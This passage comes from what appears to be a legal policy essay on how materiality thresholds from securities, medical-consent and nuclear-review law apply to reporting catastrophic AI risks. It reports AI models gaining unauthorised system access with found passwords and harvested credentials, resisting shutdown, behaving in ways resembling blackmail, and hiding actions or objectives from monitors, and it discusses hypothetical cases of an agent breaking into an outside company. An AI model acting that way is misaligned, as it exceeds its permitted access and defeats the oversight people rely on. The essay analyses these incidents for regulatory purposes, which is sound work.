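| 40% chance of losing $5 billion | Expected loss of 2% of the company's value, which may be material | Probably disclose, since 40% is likely to count as "reasonably likely" | Disclose in a note as "reasonably possible" |
| 2% chance of losing all $100 billion | The same expected loss, though a court may give ruin extra weight | Probably no disclosure | Probably no disclosure, since 2% is likely to count as "remote" |
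| Unknown chance of losing all $100 billion | No clear answer; Park would not impose liability for fraud | Assume that it will happen, and disclose | No special rule; the company must decide whether the chance is more than slight |

Screening events by probability makes sense for financial accounts, because readers could not use a list of every imaginable disaster. It works poorly for reporting catastrophic risk, where the second and third rows cover the most important events. The 1989 instruction is still worth adopting for the third row.

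### Hindsight and the cases nobody brings

In nearly all of these disputes, the court already knew the outcome. The patients had lost their sense of smell, the dam had collapsed and the share price had fallen. Park, like Choi, worries about hindsight. Hindsight does not always decide the case, and the shareholders in *Taylor* lost even though the merger went through. But that was a fairly ordinary merger, and it is harder for judges to disregard 29 deaths.

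A second bias comes from which disputes reach court, because investors sue when they lose money. If ten companies ignore similar warnings and one of them has an explosion, the courts will see only the case in which the warning was right. The rulings therefore provide little evidence about how often such warnings come true, and even less about near misses, which may never affect a share price.

Lawsuits over harm to people other than shareholders are nevertheless common. Park cites a study by Emily Strauss, which found that 16.5% of securities class actions filed from 2010 to 2015 mainly concerned such harm. These cases were less likely to be dismissed than the average case and settled for more. Park's complaint about dismissals can still be true if the cases that survive tend to follow the worst scandals.

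The successful claims also depended on something the company had said. Matrixx called the reports unfounded, Alphabet told investors that nothing had changed, and Massey published its accident rate. These cases might lead developers to investigate less and reassure nobody, although Item 303 and the rules for public offerings still require those that sell shares to the public to discuss certain subjects.

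### Anthropic's filing for a public offering

Those rules have begun to affect frontier AI developers. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed a registration statement with the SEC to sell shares to the public. An amendment on 2 November still did not set a price or trading date, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Leaves Valuation Undecided Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026).

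A registration statement must describe the material factors that make the investment speculative or risky. Terrell notes that the SEC changed this requirement in 2020 from the "most significant" factors to "material" ones. Congress also treats initial public offerings more strictly than most other disclosures. It protects many predictions from private lawsuits if a company attaches meaningful warnings, but not those made in an initial public offering.

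Anthropic's risk factors section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the company disclosed actual incidents as well as hypothetical ones. Four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed someone's personal information.

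Several other warnings describe past events. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic admitting that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Anthropic also states that its most capable models "have demonstrated" capabilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. This is a dangerous capability finding, for which SB 53 does not require an incident report. Mills adds that Anthropic told investors that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down.

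This wording follows the lesson of *Alphabet* and *Facebook*. If Anthropic had written only that its safeguards "could" fail, readers of its earlier public disclosures could easily have spotted the omission. Some of its other warnings mention only future events. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that misaligned behaviour in internal use "could undermine" the company's research, including its safety research. That warning would be misleading if Anthropic already knew of a serious case in which such behaviour had undermined its research. The company also warns that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline", because the models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives.

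Anthropic's reassurances may create more legal risk than its warnings. Mills reports that the company found no evidence that the models in the evaluation incidents pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. This finding is useful if the search was thorough. If investigators later found such evidence in records the company already had, investors might compare the statement with Matrixx's denial or with Google's two weeks of records. A careful developer would say which records it searched and what it could not check.

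Critics disagree with Anthropic about emphasis more than about individual facts. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the company plays down the danger and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. His *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) points out that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The central passage does begin "Concerns have been raised", although it adds that some of those concerns came from inside the company. Under *Basic*, this emphasis could matter if it left investors with a lower estimate of the risk than Anthropic's own leaders hold. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. But anyone can read that estimate in the news, so it is already part of the total mix.

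Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing offers little to people who aren't investors, and wants AI companies to write a second prospectus about risks to the public. The objection is fair, but it applies to the law rather than the filing. Anthropic explains on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. That duty governs how directors run the company, but what the company must tell the SEC still depends on what matters to a reasonable investor.

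The difference could be large. EconoTimes mentions reports that some investors were discussing a valuation of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion. California's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic property damage is less than 0.1% of that. Investors would care about a $1 billion disaster mainly because of how lawmakers and customers might respond.

A public company must update its risk factors every quarter if they have materially changed, and investors sued Alphabet for allegedly failing to do so. Since 2023, the SEC has also required public companies to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. That rule covers only incidents that endanger the company's own systems or the information in them. In Case A, the outside company might have to report the intrusion if its shares were publicly traded and the intrusion was material to its investors.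 The developer whose agent broke in would probably not have to report it.

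## How courts have judged small risks to patients and the public

Courts have to decide how small a risk to someone's life or health must be before that person need not be told about it. The main rulings come from the law on consent to medical treatment and on environmental review of nuclear plants.

### A 1% chance of paralysis

In 1959, Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old FBI clerk-typist, had spinal surgery for severe back pain. His mother asked the surgeon, William Spence, whether the operation was serious, and he told her it was no more serious than any other. A day after the operation, Canterbury fell out of his hospital bed, and within hours he was almost completely paralysed from the waist down. He still needed crutches when his case came to trial nine years later.

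Spence testified that about 1% of these operations lead to paralysis even without an accident, which he called "a very slight possibility". He thought it was bad practice to mention the risk because patients might refuse surgery they needed. The trial judge ruled for him without letting the jury decide.

In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit treated a risk as material if knowing about it would probably matter to a reasonable patient who faced the same choice about treatment. This test closely resembles the reasonable-investor standard and depends on the same two factors, how often the injury happens and how bad it is. The court added that a "very small chance of death or serious disablement may well be significant".

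The judges refused to set a percentage. In a footnote, they listed how earlier courts had ruled:

| Risk | Chance | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Death, paralysis or other injury | 3% | Doctor had to disclose |
| Loss of an eye | 1.5% | Doctor not liable |
| Loss of hearing | 1% | Doctor had to disclose |
| Perforated oesophagus | 0.2% to 0.4% | Doctor not liable |
| Aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow | 1 in 800,000 | Doctor not liable |

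The doctor had to disclose a 1% risk to hearing but was not liable over a 1.5% risk to an eye, so the rulings do not follow the percentages. This may be because the patient in the eye case already knew of the danger. The D.C. Circuit cites that case for the rule that doctors need not explain hazards a patient has already discovered, which is the total-mix idea again.

When *Canterbury* was decided, most US courts let the medical profession set the threshold for disclosing a risk by asking what doctors customarily told their patients. The *Canterbury* court rejected this because medical experts are needed to say how likely paralysis is, but have no special knowledge of whether a patient would care about that risk. By the same reasoning, AI developers are well placed to estimate what a model can do, but industry custom should not decide which findings are important enough to report.

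The court also held that doctors must volunteer the information, because frightened or uninformed patients may not know what to ask. This duty comes from the patient's dependence on the doctor. Basic, by contrast, could have answered "no comment" to questions about its merger. An AI developer has no comparable relationship with the public unless a law creates one.

Consent law would still be a poor way to enforce reporting of near misses, because a patient can win only if the undisclosed risk causes harm and a prudent person would have refused the treatment. If Canterbury had recovered normally, Spence would not have been liable for failing to disclose the risk.

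### One good eye

Maree Whitaker had been almost blind in her right eye since an injury at the age of nine. In 1984, an Australian surgeon, Christopher Rogers, told her that an operation would improve the eye's appearance and probably restore some of its sight. The operation did little good, and she developed sympathetic ophthalmia, an inflammation that spreads to the other eye, and lost the sight in her left eye too.

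The condition followed about one in 14,000 of these operations, and slightly more when the patient had an earlier injury like hers. It does not always cause blindness, so the risk of the blindness she suffered was even lower. Rogers said it had not occurred to him to mention the condition. In *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992), the High Court of Australia nevertheless upheld the ruling that he should have warned her, leaving in place her damages of about A$808,000.

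Under the court's test, doctors must disclose a risk if a reasonable patient in the same situation would probably care about it, or if they should realise that it matters to this particular patient. Whitaker had questioned Rogers "incessantly" about complications and had asked whether something could cover her good eye during surgery. The judges decided the case on the basis of this known concern. They thought a reasonable person with one good eye might also have wanted the warning, but they did not need to rule on that. *Rogers* therefore does not establish that doctors must mention every one-in-14,000 risk to everyone.

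Some doctors had testified that they would have mentioned the condition only if she had specifically asked whether the operation could affect her other eye. The High Court of Australia found this opinion "curious", since a patient would need medical training to ask that question. Regulators have the same difficulty with AI developers, because an official who has never heard of a model hiding actions from its monitors is unlikely to ask whether a developer's model has done so.

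### Why a percentage is not enough

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered a risk with two stages. Nadine Montgomery was diabetic and just over five feet tall, and in 1999 she was expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers have a 9–10% chance of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the pelvis. If this happens, the baby has about a 0.2% chance of an injury to the nerves of the arm, and a chance below 0.1% of cerebral palsy or death from lack of oxygen. Multiplying the probabilities gives an overall chance of about 1 in 5,000 for the nerve injury and less than 1 in 10,000 for cerebral palsy or death. Her son suffered both the nerve injury and cerebral palsy.

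Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, had not mentioned shoulder dystocia because she thought a grave outcome was very unlikely. The Scottish courts agreed with McLellan. The UK Supreme Court held that they had concentrated on the small risk of a grave outcome, when McLellan should have told her patient about the substantial risk of shoulder dystocia. Shoulder dystocia is an emergency even if the baby is unharmed. An AI agent's escape can likewise be worth reporting even if that escape has only a tiny chance of ending in mass death.

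McLellan also said that if she warned diabetic women, they would all ask for a caesarean. She offered this as a reason not to warn them, but it is strong evidence that the risk was material. Likewise, a developer who argues that publishing a test result would make people oppose a model's release is giving evidence that the result is material.

The court held that materiality "cannot be reduced to percentages". It also depends on the nature of the harm, its effect on the patient's life, how much the patient values the benefits, and the alternatives. A one-in-10,000 risk may be worth taking to cure a cancer but not when a safer delivery is available.

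The case also shows how poor measurement can make a numerical cut-off fail. McLellan would have offered a caesarean if she had expected the baby to weigh more than 4 kg. Her ultrasound estimate was 3.9 kg, plus or minus 10%, which gives a range of about 3.5 kg to 4.3 kg. She ignored the margin because allowing for it would have meant operating on "virtually all diabetics". She had also calculated the weight for a date five days before the planned delivery, and accepted at trial that the right date would have put the estimate above 4 kg. The baby weighed 4.25 kg. The weapons result in Case B has a much wider margin of error, so a rule based only on the central estimate would be even less reliable there.

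Guidance from the UK's General Medical Council, which the court quoted with approval, requires doctors to tell patients about a possible serious outcome even if it is very unlikely, and about less serious complications if they are frequent. This rule doesn't involve multiplying probability by severity and is easy to apply, although someone still has to decide what counts as serious. The court also warned doctors against "bombarding" patients with technical information.

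### The same test with a different audience

Courts answer nearly the same question very differently for patients and investors. Whitaker was entitled to be told about a risk of roughly one in 14,000. The same chance that a company will lose its entire value takes less than a cent off the value of a $100 share, and it is hard to imagine a court calling that material.

The threshold is lower for people who would suffer the harm themselves, even though the legal test has hardly changed. The main reason is that they cannot spread their risk as investors can. Investors can hold shares in many companies, so gains in one may offset losses in another, but Whitaker had only one working eye. She also stood to gain fairly little from the operation and could easily have gone without it.

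Part of the gap has other causes. A doctor is talking to one person about one decision, so an extra warning takes perhaps a minute, while a large company could list thousands of remote risks. Hindsight may also contribute, although the court in *Canterbury* told juries to judge a doctor by foresight. And Whitaker had made her concern unusually plain. But the gap is very large, and I doubt these points explain most of it.

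If an AI reporting statute covers "material" risks without saying to whom they must be material, a developer could apply the threshold used for investors. A much smaller probability should be enough to make a risk material to the people it might kill.

### Nuclear waste and "sheer luck"

US environmental law applies a similar test to risks to whole communities. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions and show the public that they have done so, but it does not require them to make the safest choice.

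In 2010, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded that plants could safely store spent fuel for 60 years after their licences expired, up from 30. When it leaves the reactor, this fuel is radioactive enough to kill someone nearby within minutes. The NRC also concluded that a permanent underground store would be available "when necessary", although the government had just abandoned its only planned site.

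In *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012), the D.C. Circuit overturned two of the NRC's conclusions about storing spent nuclear fuel. The NRC had not studied what would happen if no permanent store ever opened. It had also found that fires in the storage pools were very unlikely, but had not studied their consequences. The court held that an agency must examine the consequences unless the harm is so "remote and speculative" that its probability is effectively zero.

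This is almost the reverse of the accounting rule for loss contingencies, which lets a company leave out a ruinous loss if it judges the chance remote. The states and environmental groups wanted any risk above zero to trigger a full environmental impact statement. The court refused, because an agency may weigh both the probability and the severity of harm and still find the expected harm insignificant.

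Several pools had already leaked into groundwater, and the NRC reasoned that future leaks would be harmless because past ones had had negligible effects on health. The D.C. Circuit replied that the earlier leaks might have been harmless only because of local conditions "or even sheer luck". The same problem applies to Case A, in which the agent did no damage in the outside company's system. The developer would need to know whether a safeguard stopped the agent or whether it had no reason to break anything before treating the lack of damage as reassuring.

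The agency redid its study, and the D.C. Circuit (2016) upheld the new version.

### Is a terrorist attack too remote to study?

Federal appeals courts have disagreed about a risk that is hard to quantify. After the September 2001 attacks, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group, wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to study a possible terrorist attack on a proposed fuel store at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. The NRC refused on principle. It reasoned that an attack was too far removed from its licensing decision, that the risk of one could not be quantified, that the request demanded a worst-case analysis, and that a public process was the wrong place for security matters.

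The Ninth Circuit rejected all of these arguments in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006). The NRC was conducting a "top to bottom" review of security against terrorism, and the judges could not reconcile that with its claim that an attack was too remote to consider. The court in the mining case had likewise treated the insiders' share purchases as evidence of what they really believed. An AI developer that pays for round-the-clock monitoring to guard against a model's escape would similarly struggle to call an escape far-fetched.

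The court also held that an agency can study an unlikely disaster without an exact probability, by looking at how an attack might happen, where the plant is vulnerable and how much radiation might escape. This is useful for AI because a developer may be able to describe how a model could cause a catastrophe long before anyone can credibly estimate the probability.

The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, reached the opposite result in 2009, when the state asked for a study of an aircraft attack on the Oyster Creek nuclear plant. The court thought the link between renewing the plant's licence and a terrorist attack was too weak for NEPA to apply. It also accepted that the NRC had already considered sabotage and found that it would do no more damage than a severe accident, which the agency had studied. A lawyer for the nuclear industry's trade association sent the opinion to federal licensing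 judges in Bauser (2009), *Recent Court of Appeals Decision in New Jersey Dep't. of Environmental Protection*.

The second reason is easier to defend, because studying another cause of a meltdown may add little if the agency already knows how bad the meltdown would be. *NEPA and terrorism* (2009), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, called the first reason "troubling" because the court had ignored the purposes of the statute. Applied to AI, the first reason would excuse developers from considering nearly all misuse, since a person who builds a weapon with a model's help is also an outsider making a free choice. SB 53 avoids this by covering risks to which a model would "materially contribute".

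The Ninth Circuit kept its rule in *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), where it required the US Navy to consider the risk of a terrorist attack on a site in downtown San Diego and found that the Navy had done so adequately.

### More deference to agencies

Agencies can now defend their environmental studies more easily. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the US Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to an agency's choices about how deeply to study environmental effects, as long as those choices fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness".

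The D.C. Circuit applied that decision in July 2026, in *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026). Environmental groups argued that the NRC had not properly considered how ageing parts and climate change might make severe reactor accidents more likely. The NRC had weighted the consequences of such accidents by their probability and rated their environmental impact as "small". Its latest estimates were on average about 120 times lower than an upper limit it had already classed as small, and the other factors it had identified would raise the risk only four- or fivefold. The court upheld the rating. It distinguished the 2012 case because this time the agency had studied the accidents themselves instead of relying only on its inspectors.

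With a margin that wide, the conclusion holds even if the estimate is badly wrong. AI developers have no comparable operating data from which to calculate such a margin. *Seven County* doesn't give them a claim to deference either, because courts defer to a public agency that has published its reasoning, while a developer deciding not to report an incident is judging its own conduct in private.

### Who can act on the warning

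The comparison with patients breaks down because patients can do more with the information. Whitaker could have declined her operation, and Montgomery could have had a caesarean. A member of the public can decline to use a model but cannot refuse its deployment, and a pathogen made with its help would also infect people who had never used it. Someone who learned of the result in Case B could do little more than complain to the company or a politician. Complaints can still have an effect, as California's response to this year's incidents shows.

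A risk spread over many people can also be small for each of them but large in total. Suppose a test result implies a one-in-14,000 chance of a pandemic that kills a million people. With eight billion people in the world, each person's chance of dying is about 1 in 112 million, far below the 1 in 800,000 for which a court had found a doctor not liable. Someone who considered each person's risk separately might therefore dismiss it, but a regulator responsible for the whole population can add the individual risks together, which gives about 71 expected deaths.

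So a regulator is probably the better first recipient for Case B, provided it judges importance on behalf of the people at risk and has some power to act. California's proposed shutdown power would help. But regulators can become complacent. In the 2012 case, the NRC had cited its own inspections as a reason not to worry about leaks. The court summarised this as an argument that nothing would go wrong because the agency was "on duty". Some public account of what the regulator has received is a reasonable check on complacency.

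The public account need not include everything. When the Diablo Canyon dispute returned to court in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011), the Ninth Circuit refused to give the group sensitive security information even in a closed hearing. *Canterbury* suggests that whoever withholds information should have to justify it. A doctor may withhold a risk if hearing about it would harm the patient, but the doctor must produce evidence of that harm, and a fear that the patient will refuse treatment is not enough. Similarly, a developer could have to show the regulator that publishing a finding would help someone build a weapon, and could not withhold the finding just because it expected opposition to the model's release.

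Case A is different because the outside company is in nearly the same position as a patient. The developer knows which company it is, and the company can change its passwords and check its systems as soon as it is told. The developer should warn it directly even if the chance of further damage is small.

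## What goes wrong when the test is applied to catastrophic risk

The probability-magnitude test comes from disputes over a mine and a merger. Company insiders could roughly judge the odds, the company's value was a fair measure of what was at stake, and shareholders who lost money could sue. Little of this is true of an AI disaster that could kill a million people.

### Losses larger than the company

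Suppose a developer worth $500 billion learns from a test that its model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing such a disaster. The disaster would presumably bankrupt the company, so its investors' expected loss is $500 billion divided by 100,000, or $5 million. This is 0.001% of the company's value, far too little to matter to them.

The public's expected loss is ten deaths. US agencies assign a monetary value to preventing a death when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the current value at $14.2 million. At that rate, the risk costs society $142 million, about 28 times what it costs investors. The real gap is probably wider, because the calculation leaves out injuries and damage, and the department uses its figure for transport rules, not for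 disasters that could overwhelm hospitals and governments.

The gap exists because shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. In the formula for the test, (p × M) ÷ V, the loss *M* can never exceed the company's value *V*, so the result can never exceed the probability *p*. If a court set the threshold at an expected loss of 5% of the company's value, a disaster would have to be at least 5% likely to be material, whether it would kill a thousand people or a billion. A disaster that would kill a million people could therefore carry almost 50,000 expected deaths without being material.

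An investor who owns shares in many companies would lose more than their stake in the developer, because a disaster on this scale would hurt the whole market. A judge might count those losses. But the test requires judging an event in light of "the company activity", which suggests one company, and share prices would be a poor measure of deaths even if the wider losses counted.

Lawmakers can fix this by defining magnitude as harm to the public, as SB 53 does with its threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. This change is easy to draft, but it removes the limit that kept very unlikely events out of the test.

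### When almost any probability is enough

Suppose a law required a report whenever the expected number of deaths reached one. Developers would have to report any incident with at least a 2% chance of killing 50 people, a 1 in a million chance of killing a million, or about a 1 in 8 billion chance of killing everyone alive. No developer could show that a false entry in a model's log had less than a 1 in 8 billion chance of leading to human extinction, so developers would have to report nearly everything.

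How much the remote disasters matter depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. The table compares two invented patterns, both starting with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that kills at least 100 people. In the first, no disaster can kill more than 8 billion.

| | Ten times as many deaths is 10 times less likely | Ten times as many deaths is 100 times less likely |
|---|---|---|
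| Chance of at least 100 deaths | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of at least 10,000 deaths | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Chance of at least 1 million deaths | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 billion |
| Share of expected deaths from disasters that kill more than 10,000 | About 75% | About 1% |

A regulator that ignored disasters with more than 10,000 deaths because they are unlikely would miss three quarters of the expected deaths under the first pattern and almost none under the second.

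Both patterns are heavy-tailed, or fat-tailed, which means that the probability of a loss falls more slowly than exponentially as the loss grows (Weitzman 2009, *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*). Human height, by contrast, has a thin tail, and nobody is three times as tall as the average adult. Weitzman argued that we cannot learn how fat a tail is from experience alone, because the largest events are too rare to count. He estimated a 1% chance that the world would warm by more than 20°C in about two centuries if governments tightened climate policy only gradually, but he called such figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

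Under Weitzman's assumptions, the expected loss has no upper limit unless the analyst puts a finite value on the survival of civilisation, and the result then depends heavily on that value. He concluded that anyone who leaves unlikely catastrophes out of a cost-benefit analysis should have to explain why they do not matter.

His fellow economist William Nordhaus (2010) replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that the expected loss is unlimited only if the tail is very fat or society is extremely averse to large losses. The mathematics implies that people would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting Earth were one in 100 billion billion, which no society would do. Nordhaus agreed that tail events are sometimes extremely important, but he found no convincing real case of unlimited expected loss.

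Nordhaus is right on this narrow point for reporting too. The number of people alive limits the deaths, unless the law also counts future generations, so the expected loss is finite. But the tail can still account for most of the deaths when the expected loss is finite, as it does in the first pattern in the table.

Nordhaus made another point that is more useful for drafting a rule. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they should not affect asteroid policy, however terrible they would be. Similarly, a report about an unlikely catastrophe is worth requiring only if someone who reads it could make the catastrophe less likely.

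### Should the law ignore tiny probabilities?

One way to avoid a flood of reports is to treat any probability below some floor as zero. Philosophers have argued about this for years, often using an example called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet, which contains $1, and promises to bring you $1 billion tomorrow. If you maximize expected value (probability multiplied by value), you should hand over the wallet if you think there is more than a one in a billion chance that the stranger will keep the promise. Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), concludes that people should discount very small probabilities to zero, whatever the stakes.

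A better argument for a reporting floor is that a legal duty should not depend on a difference in probability that nobody can detect. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* points out that evidence is often too coarse to distinguish one tiny probability from another. A safety team might be able to tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, but nothing it could observe would show whether an odd log entry carried a risk of 1 in 100 million or 1 in 10 billion.

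The case against a floor is that small risks add up. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) shows that if everyone ignores each risk below a threshold, the ignored risks together can make somebody's death nearly certain. Suppose a law ignored any event with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to catastrophe, and developers saw 50,000 independent events a year just below that line. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be about 39%, yet none of the events would be reportable. Real events would mostly carry far less risk, but a total of 50,000 is not absurd, given the tens of thousands of incidents under investigation in September.

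The regulator could lower the floor to allow for the number of events, but Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that it would then have to know about all the other risks people face, now and later, which defeats the purpose of a simple rule. Replying to critics in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022), Stefánsson and Lundgren report that the risk researchers Aven and Seif still defend the principle as useful in practice. Their defense seems fair as a description of what agencies have to do, since no agency can read everything.

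A developer could also evade a floor by dividing one risk into many. *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* notes that every outcome becomes improbable if described in enough detail. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) starts from the similar problem that some lotteries consist entirely of unlikely outcomes that nobody should ignore. The developer in Case B, whose test suggested that a model might help novices with a weapon, could list every combination of weapon, attacker and city as a separate risk and find that none reached the floor. A law with a floor would therefore have to specify the category of outcome it applies to, such as any attack that kills more than 50 people.

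No general theory is likely to settle the matter. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of choice under uncertainty has at least one unattractive feature. It may recommend giving up any certain benefit for a tiny enough chance of an enormous one, or passing up a gain, however large, to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A theory can avoid both only if it allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

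For reporting, asking for a plausible mechanism of harm is more practical than asking for a numerical estimate. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) consider the objection that even dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world. They answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. There is a plausible way for the theft of a model's weights to lead to mass harm, but usually none for a misspelt file name.

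Some writers think the debate is irrelevant to AI. The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, supports him. Assuming business as usual, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 types of AI risk. Even with practical safety measures, they put it above 5% for all 24.

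The survey's examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion, but at the US government's value of a life, a million deaths would be 142 times worse than a $100 billion loss. Much of the 10% could therefore come from the smaller disaster. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 85%, so either the risks overlap heavily or the experts overestimated some of them.

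Price's point is also about the total risk from AI, while a reporting rule applies to particular events. Someone could believe AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and still think that the agent in Case A, which entered an outside company's system and did no damage, had almost no chance of causing one.

### The chance that the estimate is wrong

No AI disaster has killed a million people, so developers cannot calculate the odds of one from past cases. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the lack of historical data among the reasons such risks are hard to model. It also notes that the EU's Code of Practice accepts risk estimates as scores, matrices, probability distributions or words. This flexibility is reasonable when nobody knows the probability, but a regulator cannot multiply "unlikely" by "high impact" and compare the results between companies.

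A developer might instead produce a detailed argument that the risk is extremely small. Ord and colleagues explain why even a good argument of this kind deserves only limited trust. The probability it arrives at holds only if the argument is sound. Let *D* be the disaster, *S* the argument being sound and *F* the argument being flawed. Then:

**P(D) = P(S) × P(D|S) + P(F) × P(D|F)**

The first half is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second half is the same calculation for the case where the argument is flawed.

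Suppose a developer argues that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10 million. An outside reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, making the overall risk about 100 times the developer's figure. Even if the developer refined its calculation until it reached 1 in 10 billion, the overall risk would still be about 1 in 100,000. To reduce it much, either the chance of a flaw or the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to fall.

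Flaws can be in the theory, in the model that applies it to the case, or in the arithmetic. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield four to eight megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

Ord and colleagues also examine a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some people had feared that the machine could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. The analysis used about 30 steps to estimate that the probability was below 1 in 500 million a year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated probability of disaster. The machine had run for five years when two researchers noticed that the analysis had treated the Earth's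 survival as evidence of safety, even though nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. Their corrected figure was lower than the original, so the flaw had not hidden any known danger, but nobody could have been sure of that while the machine was running.

An estimate of 1 in 10 million has far more room for error above it than below, whereas a flawed mid-range estimate could just as easily be too high as too low. For the same reason, the correction matters much less for larger risks. If the developer had estimated 10%, a small chance of a flaw would barely change the result.

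The chance of disaster if the argument is wrong, 1 in 1,000 in the example, is also mostly guesswork. Ord and colleagues admit that it is the hardest part of the formula to estimate. They also note that their own argument might be mistaken, but that this does little to solve the problem. In the example, even someone 90% sure that their method was wrong should raise the developer's estimate about elevenfold.

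Courts face this problem when they review scientific risks. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist cited a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance that a physicist has made a mistake is far higher, so a court that accepted the number would in effect be ruling on the physicist's reliability.

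A safety case is more reliable when it rests on several independent arguments. The main analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider argued that they would evaporate. If they did not evaporate, they would also keep their electric charge, and would be harmless for a different reason. If both arguments failed, the long survival of certain dense stars showed that any black holes would grow too slowly to matter.

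An AI developer could similarly argue that its model can't build a weapon, that monitors would notice if the model tried to help someone else build one, and that other controls would then stop it. But these arguments may not be independent. A model that recognises when someone is testing it could hide its abilities from the capability test and behave well in front of the monitors, so a single flaw would defeat much of the argument. This is a reason to take Case C seriously, since the model hid three actions from its monitors and so weakened the evidence for several safeguards at once.

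### The company does the estimating

*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, written by the physicist Richard Feynman after the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the lower ones from management. Feynman observed that, by management's estimate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

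NASA lost two shuttles over the programme's 135 flights, *Challenger* and then *Columbia* in 2003. If management's estimate had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

Managers can arrive at a figure like this without lying. Ord and colleagues warn that people who want a particular answer, whether they oppose a technology or advocate it, tend to build models that produce that answer. A reporting threshold based on probability makes the temptation worse. If the law required reports above 1 in 10,000, an organisation with NASA's two sets of estimates would have to report if it used its engineers' estimate, but not if it used its managers'.

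Securities law deals with this partly by looking for estimates the company relied on. Park suggests a court should give an internal estimate more credit if several analyses agreed, if it circulated widely in the company, or if experts produced it using an accepted industry standard. He would discount an estimate that only a contrarian minority believed. Discounting minority views makes sense for fraud, where the court wants to know what the company thought, but it could be dangerous for safety reporting because a few people often see a problem first, as one team at OpenAI did in May.

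Park's exemption for risks that a company cannot calculate would also reward developers for not trying to calculate them. A range would work better than a single number if the law applied the threshold to the top of the range. The developer in Case B would then have to report, because its margin of error extends to a great deal of help with a weapon. It could avoid similar reports by testing more carefully to narrow the range, so the rule would reward investigation. But a developer could draw its range too narrowly, so someone else would have to check it.

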